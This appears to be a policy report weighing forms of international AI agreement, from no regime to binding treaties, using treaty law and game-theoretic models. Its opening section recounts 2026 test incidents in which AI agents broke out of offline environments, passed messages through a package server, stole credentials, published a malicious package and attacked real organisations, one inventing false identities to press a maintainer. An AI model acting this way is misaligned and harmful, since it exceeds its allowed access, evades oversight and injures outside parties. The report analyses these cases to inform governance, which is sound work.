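# Options for a global AI regime: no agreement, declarations, framework conventions with protocols, and weak binding treaties

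## What a global AI regime is and how to judge one

A global AI regime would be the set of rules, institutions and settled practices by which states govern artificial intelligence together. States already have such regimes for civil aviation, trade and ozone-depleting chemicals. They have nothing comparable for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at a given time. Governments disagree about whether they need one, and those that want one disagree about how far it should bind them. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have the most to lose from rules that other states write, and neither will easily accept them.

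### Why the risk crosses borders

The case for an international agreement rests on the claim that a model built in one country can do harm in another. For years people defended this claim mostly by reasoning that software travels over the internet and costs almost nothing to copy. In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

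OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on July 21. During an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models had reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline and had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. The test required each AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Agents that got stuck reached the internet through weaknesses they found in the internal server that supplied their software packages. They also used the server as a message board, although OpenAI had given them no way to communicate with one another. On July 10, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Within two days, agents looking for the answers to the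 test had used stolen access and previously unknown software flaws to gain administrator-level control, or close to it, of several of the company's server clusters.

OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw agents using forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The alarm that led to the discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

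The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, so the models did not need to break out, although their instructions said they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's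 application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. When Anthropic published, it had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and revised its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

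Other developers and testers had similar trouble. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission on August 5. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing models from American companies. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so no model escaped, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

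This evidence is limited because all of these incidents arose in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that normally ship with the models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the assigned task. Still, people in any country can install a package from a public registry. Some of the models involved had also never gone on sale, so a rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would not yet have applied to them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, which limits what any one government can achieve by restraining its own companies.

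The European Union shows how much a single jurisdiction can do. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public. In October the Commission asked for details, including whether the intrusions had hit any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The EU has this leverage because the companies want to do business there, and a small state without such a market has much less. But even the EU's law has a relevant gap. It exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers what a model does during testing. Lawyers call a clause that exempts an activity or an actor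 from a set of duties a carve-out.

### Treaties, declarations and consent

No government stands above states, and with few exceptions international law binds a state only to rules it has accepted. Consent is hard to get in a multipolar world, where several states have real power and none can impose terms on the rest. Writers on advanced AI also use "multipolar" to describe a future in which many AI systems compete and none dominates. Either condition can exist without the other, since one state might host a dozen competing systems, or several rival states might all depend on one company's model. The distribution of power among states is the one that matters for treaties, because treaties are bargains between governments.

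Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, protocol, covenant or pact can therefore be a treaty, depending on whether the parties meant to create legal duties. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

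A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically but do not intend to be legally binding. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, whose parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. States injured by a breach of a treaty can make a legal claim, demand reparation and retaliate in proportion to the injury, whereas after a breach of a declaration they can only complain and apply political pressure. It is uncertain how much this difference changes what states do, especially when no court or agency enforces the treaty. Abbott and colleagues leave the matter open, but observe that governments choose their wording carefully enough to suggest they think the difference matters.

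A state usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by it. Ratification is the formal act that establishes to other states its consent to be bound. Many constitutions require a domestic vote first; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and only after it enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified it. This can take years. Negotiators finished the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 23 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980.

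### Five measures of an agreement

Whether a text is binding is only one of its important features. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, measure how "legalized" an arrangement is on three scales. Each scale is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule binds in law. It ranges from an unconditional treaty duty to an express statement that the text creates no duty. Much of international law lies in between, because drafters have many ways to loosen a binding text. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for instance, need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

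Precision is how clearly a rule states what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." National legal systems cope well with vague rules because courts and agencies clarify them case by case. Few such bodies exist between states, so the governments that a vague rule should restrain usually interpret it themselves. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. If everyone already drives at 50, an instruction to drive slowly may reduce speeds more than a limit of 55.

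Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is highly binding and precise, and it also delegates a lot of authority.

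Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition how demanding the rules are and whether anyone obeys them. An agreement could therefore score well on all their scales and still do very little, so judging its effect on safety requires measuring those two things as well.

Participation means which states join and how much of the regulated activity they account for. For AI, the second matters far more. An agreement among the two or three states that host the frontier developers would cover most of what there is to regulate, while an agreement among 150 other states would cover little. A state that stays out may become a free rider, benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Carve-outs reduce coverage further, since a state can be a full party to a treaty that exempts its military laboratories.

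The other measure is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They introduced the idea to explain why a good compliance record can mislead. In their analogy, a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and rival powers have reasons to choose easy ones. If all AI companies already published safety policies, a treaty obliging them to do so would have nearly perfect compliance but a depth close to zero. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation at the time of signing or from the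 trend before it, and admit that both estimates are crude.

The form of a text is a poor guide to these other qualities, as two agreements from Abbott and colleagues' survey show. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general, and many were closer to encouragement than to orders, so a government could honour them with little change of policy. The Helsinki Final Act was not legally binding but was moderately precise. Similarly, an AI treaty might oblige its parties to "take appropriate measures" for safety, while a non-binding declaration might name the dangerous abilities to test for, the models to test and the deadline for testing. The declaration would give a regulator clearer guidance, but other states would have no legal claim if the regulator did nothing.

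### The test case

It is easier to compare forms of agreement using a single concrete situation. Suppose a developer in one country finds, before release, that its new model can break into critical systems such as power grids, hospitals and banks without human help. A rival developer, six months behind, is based in a state that has not joined whatever agreement exists.

This goes beyond what happened in 2026, when the known victims included a hosting platform and a security firm and no developer reported an attack on a power grid. But it does not go far beyond. OpenAI's models discovered and combined unknown flaws in real systems, and Anthropic's got in through weak passwords and other basic openings of a kind that many organisations have. The story includes a rival because a rival limits what restraint can achieve. If the first developer stops and the second does not, the world gains about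 six months to repair its defences. Five questions help show what a given regime would do.

1. Must the developer test the model? If it need not, the danger may come to light only through an accident. A duty to test has to specify which models and which abilities it covers, and also the moment by which testing must happen, since a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. Testing has its own hazards, as every one of the 2026 incidents arose during a test, so the duty needs rules on containment to go with it.

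2. Must anyone tell other states? A warning would let them repair their systems in time. It would also inform a rival that the ability is within reach, which gives governments a motive to keep quiet. Even a simple line for reporting incidents between Washington and Beijing would be a partial answer.

3. Can anyone require a halt? After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI shut down the research model responsible and delayed some of its training runs, and it did so by its own decision. A company with a competitor six months behind has a strong reason to decide differently. The power to overrule it could lie with a national regulator or an international body, or with nobody.

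4. Who checks? Verification is the means by which the parties to an agreement find out whether the others keep their duties. Developers' reports about themselves are a weak substitute, even when the developer is candid: Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and its first diagnosis lasted less than two months. Both Anthropic and OpenAI turned to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate, but on terms that each company had agreed to. A government that doubted a foreign developer's account would want inspectors with access that the developer could not refuse.

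5. What happens to a state that refuses? A party that breaks its duties faces legal claims and proportionate retaliation from the states it injures. A state that never joined owes nothing under the treaty, and the members can reach it only by other means, such as restricting trade in advanced chips or offering benefits for joining. In the test case this is the state where the rival works.

With no global regime, each state relies on its own laws, arrangements with particular partners and companies' voluntary promises. A declaration commits governments to shared aims politically but not legally. A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions. Specific duties are added by protocols, which are later treaties under the same convention and usually need their own ratification. A weak binding treaty creates legal duties that negotiators have diluted or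 filled with exceptions, often under pressure from industry. A strict treaty with verification would set precise limits on frontier development and give inspectors the power to check them. States have not adopted such a treaty for AI, but it serves as the standard for judging the other options.

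## Why rival powers tend to agree on shallow terms

Most treaties that limit what states may do require only modest changes. Political scientists and economists developed an explanation for this long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI, working mainly from the cases of pollution, tariffs and weapons.

It begins with the cost of restraint. In the test case, a government that holds its developer back gives up revenue, military uses of the model and perhaps a six-month lead. Critics of a pause make this point often. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

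When one country restrains itself, every country benefits, including free riders, and no one can compel a state to contribute. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot make the offender appear or accept a punishment. A state will therefore accept only duties that benefit it on balance, and these are mostly close to what it would have done anyway.

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal put the same idea in terms of bargaining. Where a rule needs the agreement of all significant parties, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party." He called this the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to the assumptions that decisions need unanimity, that states weigh the consequences of each option, and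 that each state cares only about its own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or pressure sometimes move a reluctant party, but thought the process favours those who want to do less.

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% holds if each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation, but even a threat to abandon cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

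The historical cases that Downs and colleagues use mostly fit their argument. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, roughly what both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and several parties broke it by building ships over the agreed size. The later START treaty is harder for them to explain, because it cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% and had no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can tell how many weapons it would otherwise have kept.

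### A treaty among ten states

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what sort of treaty could last with no third party to enforce it. In his model, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a model with ten identical states, a state that restrains its developers loses 3.5 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that does this alone ends up 2.5 worse off, so without a treaty none of them does it. If all ten restrain their developers, each loses 3.5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 6.5 per state and 65 in total.

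Now suppose some of the states form a treaty and decide jointly whether to restrain themselves. Three members would not do so, because each would give up 3.5 for a benefit of 3. With four members, each would receive 4 and gain 0.5. None of the four would want to leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves too, and the state that left would lose its gain of 0.5. No outsider would want to join either, because it already gains 4 and as a fifth member would gain only 1.5, a benefit of 5 less the 3.5 it gave up. The treaty therefore stays at four. Its members gain 2 between them and the six outsiders gain 24, for a total of 26 out of a possible 65.

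A treaty among all ten states would fall apart. If any one state left, the other nine would still find restraint worthwhile and continue it, so the state that left would receive a payoff of 9 instead of 6.5.

Barrett's own version of the model lets states choose how much to do, and its results are bleaker. A study published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applies it to ten countries that share a pollution problem. The stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring. If the model includes only two countries, both sign.

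Raising the stakes does not make cooperation easier. If the benefit in the ten-state example doubles to 2, restraint becomes worthwhile with only two members, so the stable treaty shrinks to two. That treaty yields 33 of a possible 165, or a fifth of the potential gain instead of two fifths. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains.

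A penalty on outsiders changes the outcome. A state that stays out saves 3.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2.5. If every outsider faces a penalty above 2.5, such as a loss of trade, each state does better inside, so all ten join and the penalty is never imposed. The ozone treaty used trade restrictions in this way. But the threat has to be believable, and punishing usually hurts the punisher too, as well as risking retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that if outsiders can retaliate, a trade penalty at best creates a tipping point, so that a state benefits from joining only once enough others have joined. In their laboratory experiments, groups did better when the penalty required a large enough majority than when any one player could trigger it.

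The stable treaty has only four members, but they do everything required of them. Governments can instead admit every state and lower the duties until none wants to leave. Barrett points out that free riding is then less visible, because every state is a member but does too little. Such a treaty appeals to governments that want to be seen to cooperate.

### When one developer is enough

In the example so far, each state's restraint removes a share of the danger. Some dangers depend instead on whoever does the least to prevent them, which economists call a weakest-link problem. If several villages share a dyke, for example, its lowest stretch determines whether they all flood.

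Suppose that one unrestrained developer anywhere is enough to cause the harm. Each of the ten states gains 10 if all of them restrain their developers, and nothing if even one does not. If only four states join a treaty, each member now loses 3.5 and is no safer.

| States that restrain | Benefits add up: each member / each outsider / total | Weakest link: each member / each outsider / total |
|---|---|---|
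| 4 | 0.5 / 4 / 26 | −3.5 / 0 / −14 |
| 9 | 5.5 / 9 / 58.5 | −3.5 / 0 / −31.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 / – / 65 | 6.5 / – / 65 |

The incentives also change, partly for the better. Once all ten states have joined, one that leaves saves 3.5 and loses 10, so no state has a reason to free ride. But no state wants to join until it is confident that all the others will. A treaty that enters into force only when all ten have ratified would remove the fear of being bound without the others.

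It would also give each of them a veto. If one government takes the danger less seriously and values safety at 3, it would lose 0.5 by joining. It would therefore refuse, and the other nine would forgo 58.5 between them, although they could easily afford to pay it to join. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) likewise finds, in a more general model, that cooperation among unequal states fails without such payments, but that well-designed payments can make even a treaty of all states stable.

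AI poses both kinds of problem. The harm from accidents is mostly cumulative, so each developer that contains its tests reduces the total even if others don't. If only OpenAI had contained its tests in 2026, Hugging Face would have been spared, although Anthropic's victims would still have been harmed. An agreement among a few states on how to contain tests would therefore be worth having even if others stayed out.

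Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, since an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model without working safeguards and can choose the least careful supplier. Restraint by other developers still has some value. If those developers are also the most advanced, the attacker has to use a weaker model or wait, which gives defenders time.

Loss of control could be either, depending on how far it goes. An agent that breaks into one company's servers is an accident like those of 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is concerned with something much worse. It starts from the claim that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone, and concludes that enforcement must be global. If that is right, a treaty that leaves out one capable developer only delays the danger. The claim assumes that the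 builder could not control the system and that nobody else could contain it, and experts disagree about both.

### How well the argument fits AI

The premise most open to challenge is that restraint leaves a leading state worse off. A government that loses control of its own AI suffers along with everyone else, so it may have selfish reasons to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, but this depends heavily on a judgement about payoffs. In its payoff table, the game becomes a trust dilemma when the value of mutual restraint rises from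 3 to 5, which the paper justifies by arguing that cooperation and deterrence would lower the risks.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize of winning, each pauses out of self-interest. If they think it less bad and are nearly level, both race. The intermediate cases are a trust dilemma and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The test case, with its rival six months behind, could easily become lopsided in this way. Each outcome depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see it as severe, but concede that the room for a pause still looks limited.

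Even a shared fear may not be enough if too many actors must cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts companies, universities, states and open-source communities among those developing AI, and argues that their large and growing number makes coordination harder than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This overstates the difficulty for frontier models, because treaties bind governments, which can regulate the companies and universities on their territory, and few governments host a frontier developer. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. The number matters because, as Barrett notes, two states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation by reciprocating, but this may fail with three or more. The advantage of small numbers may not last, since an ability that two countries have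 this year may be within reach of a dozen in a few years, and an agreement about that ability would then need all of them.

The small number also weakens Underdal's law, because he later restricted it to pivotal parties, those whose absence would defeat the purpose. Most states are not pivotal for frontier AI, so their reluctance need not hold others back. The law still applies in full to the United States and China, which are pivotal. Even so, a reluctant pivotal state sometimes gives way. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the United Kingdom opposed a European directive on pollution from power plants in the 1980s, when it had a veto. Other governments won over its allies with compensation, and it conceded once it was isolated. Isolating the United States or China seems harder.

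A treaty can add members without being diluted, contrary to another common belief. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces that belief to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven states set a single pollution limit by majority vote, they will adopt the limit preferred by the sixth most willing to cut pollution. If only the five most willing states join, they will adopt the third's preference, which is stricter. But if the treaty can set a different limit for each state, a reluctant newcomer can accept a small cut without loosening anyone else's limit, and there is no trade-off between breadth and depth. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, gave its members different emission targets.

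An AI treaty could likewise set strict duties for the few states that host frontier developers and require little more than incident reporting from the rest. It could then include more states without weakening the strict duties. Gilligan's argument is less useful when the reluctant state is itself a frontier power, or when any one capable state could cause the harm, because a lenient limit for that state would leave the danger in place.

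### What governments say they want

The United States is the least enthusiastic of the pivotal parties. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Free Malaysia Today. The outlet also reported that the United States joined 85 other countries in signing the summit's statement, which relies on voluntary measures. A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar sees a consistent policy of accepting voluntary coordination and rejecting anything that might lead to binding limits.

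After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen on November 19, he said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and called the technology almost entirely positive, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, Trump rates the harm from losing control as low and the value of winning as high.

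At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. China also signed both summit statements. It is more favourable to an agreement than the United States is, but Xi's published remarks did not commit it to any limits or inspections. A state that is behind also has an interest in rules that slow the leader, which is how Trump interprets the proposal. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Access to chips could in principle be a reward for joining a treaty, but Washington currently restricts it without offering China a treaty to join.

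*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only the United States appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this could provoke China into one. If only the United States is promoting a race, the two powers may be closer to a trust dilemma than their rivalry suggests. China's published statements cannot settle the question, because a government racing in secret would also call for cooperation.

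The European Union has binding rules at home and has favoured common standards abroad. Nawar describes the Paris statement, which 58 countries endorsed, as the product of a European-led push for comprehensive standards. At the Paris summit, European leaders also promoted a plan to raise €200 billion for AI and called for less bureaucracy, because they feared falling further behind the United States and China.

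Middle powers disagree among themselves. The United Kingdom, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris text. It said the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. India signed it, then hosted a summit whose statement gave more weight to development and referred to "industry-led voluntary measures". India also expects more than $200 billion of AI investment over two years, some of it from American technology companies. Most middle powers have few or no frontier models, so they would give up little by accepting strict limits on them, but their dependence on foreign companies gives them a reason not to push for such limits. Nawar urges them to help write the standards now so that they don't later have to import rules that ignore their priorities.

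### The two-thirds rule in the US Senate

An American president who wanted a deep treaty would still need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both. Underdal's reluctant party may therefore be inside the United States, and foreign negotiators have to satisfy it too. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, cites the Kyoto Protocol as a prominent example of an agreement that failed at this stage. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it had no prospect of passing.

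Presidents often avoid the rule by making an executive agreement, which can bind the United States in international law just as a treaty does. In one form, Congress approves the agreement by simple majorities in both houses. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. In another form, the president relies on powers that the Constitution or earlier laws provide, and Congress does not vote. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. President Trump withdrew, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

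An agreement that a US president makes alone is easy for the next president to abandon. It also cannot normally override an act of Congress or give the government new powers over private companies. A president could set up a hotline for AI incidents without Congress, because it requires only officials to answer it. But requiring developers to test a model before using it, or to halt when a test goes badly, would need a basis in US law. If existing statutes did not provide one, Congress would have to pass a new law.

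## No global regime: national laws, bilateral channels and voluntary accords

Frontier models are largely without a global regime at the end of 2026, although national laws, bilateral deals and company promises fill part of the gap.

### Nonregimes and regime complexes

Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, complained that scholars had studied almost only the treaties that states concluded. Without failures for comparison, nobody could tell which conditions produce agreement. They define a nonregime as an area of public policy that crosses borders and has no multilateral agreement to coordinate what states do. To exclude trivial cases such as street litter, they count an area only if at least three countries have policies on it and states could gain from cooperating. They count a treaty as a regime even if it achieves nothing.

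By that standard AI as a whole is a doubtful case, because the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drafted a binding convention on it. But the convention has no rules specific to frontier models, and frontier model safety fits the definition well. The EU's 27 members share a law that covers these models, China has its own binding rules, and every state would gain from fewer accidents.

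Some nonregimes follow failed negotiations, while others involve no formal talks at all. Governments had been discussing a forest convention since 1990 without producing a binding text, but had never opened formal talks on coral reefs. Frontier AI is closer to the coral reef case, despite getting far more publicity, because governments have not begun negotiating a treaty to limit frontier models. Dimitrov and colleagues do not count one party's suggestion as a serious effort.

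States can go generations without a global regime in a field and still cooperate usefully. The League of Nations published a report on anticompetitive business practices in 1927, but 80 years later states still had no treaty on competition policy, mainly because the United States and the EU each defended their own system. By then, 84 competition authorities had formed a network that recommended common procedures for reviewing mergers. The recommendations were not binding, but Dimitrov and colleagues judged this the most successful multilateral cooperation in the field.

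*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) uses the term "regime complex" for a loosely connected set of partial regimes with no single body in charge. Such a complex lies between one comprehensive treaty and complete fragmentation. The one for climate change includes the UN climate convention, the World Bank, the G20, scientific assessments and various deals between governments.

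Many analysts expect AI to be governed by several institutions rather than a single global one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, foresees separate institutions for scientific assessment, standards, sharing AI's benefits and collective security. Each could have its own members, and some could start work without a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever body suits it or sets up a rival one.

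AI already has some parts of such a complex, but they are limited on frontier safety. The climate complex includes a treaty that nearly every state has joined, whereas the strongest rules on frontier models are national or European.

### Rules that reach across borders

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can impose fines, demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider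 to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission cannot order a company in California to stop using a model there. Its influence abroad depends on companies finding it easier to follow the same procedures everywhere than to have separate ones for Europe, and on other governments copying the law. Earlier European rules had mixed results. Dimitrov and colleagues describe how the EU threatened in 1995 to cut off transfers of personal data to the United States unless American standards improved. The two sides compromised in 2000, but many American companies did not comply and neither government did much to enforce the agreement. European competition law spread more successfully, because countries writing their first such laws used it as a model. The AI Act could likewise become the template for states that have no rules yet, without changing policy in the United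 States or China.

American export controls reach further, limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to certain countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips.

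The November 16 rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. These controls may delay a dangerous Chinese model, but they are not safety rules, because a Chinese developer would get no more chips even if it contained its tests perfectly.

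In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. At a conference in Shanghai the following year, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). For countries that cannot build frontier models, access to the technology may matter more than limits on it. But an organisation without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, and the United States has another reason to stay out if a rival leads it.

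### The White House Accord

The main American response to the summer's incidents was a set of promises by companies. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, not just systems that exceed human abilities.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. Because the accord mentions training,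 it covers the period before release, where the EU's law is weakest.

The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what the auditors must test. The wording is also loose. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for meeting regularly and discussing standards.

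On December 3 the companies and the administration added deadlines to the pledges. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

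The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke a public promise. That may work for a missed deadline, such as the one for hiring an auditor, but a statement that companies "should" have robust controls would be much harder to enforce.

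### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Competitors who fear a race could in principle end it themselves. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing three steps to slow the development of frontier models. First, each company would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, for example that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before anyone develops it further. Finally, the limits would extend to other countries, with international inspections.

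The second step could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, including price fixing and agreements that do nothing but restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could put a joint slowdown in this category, and that a safety justification would then probably not make it legal. A promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much safer legally but would do less to stop a race.

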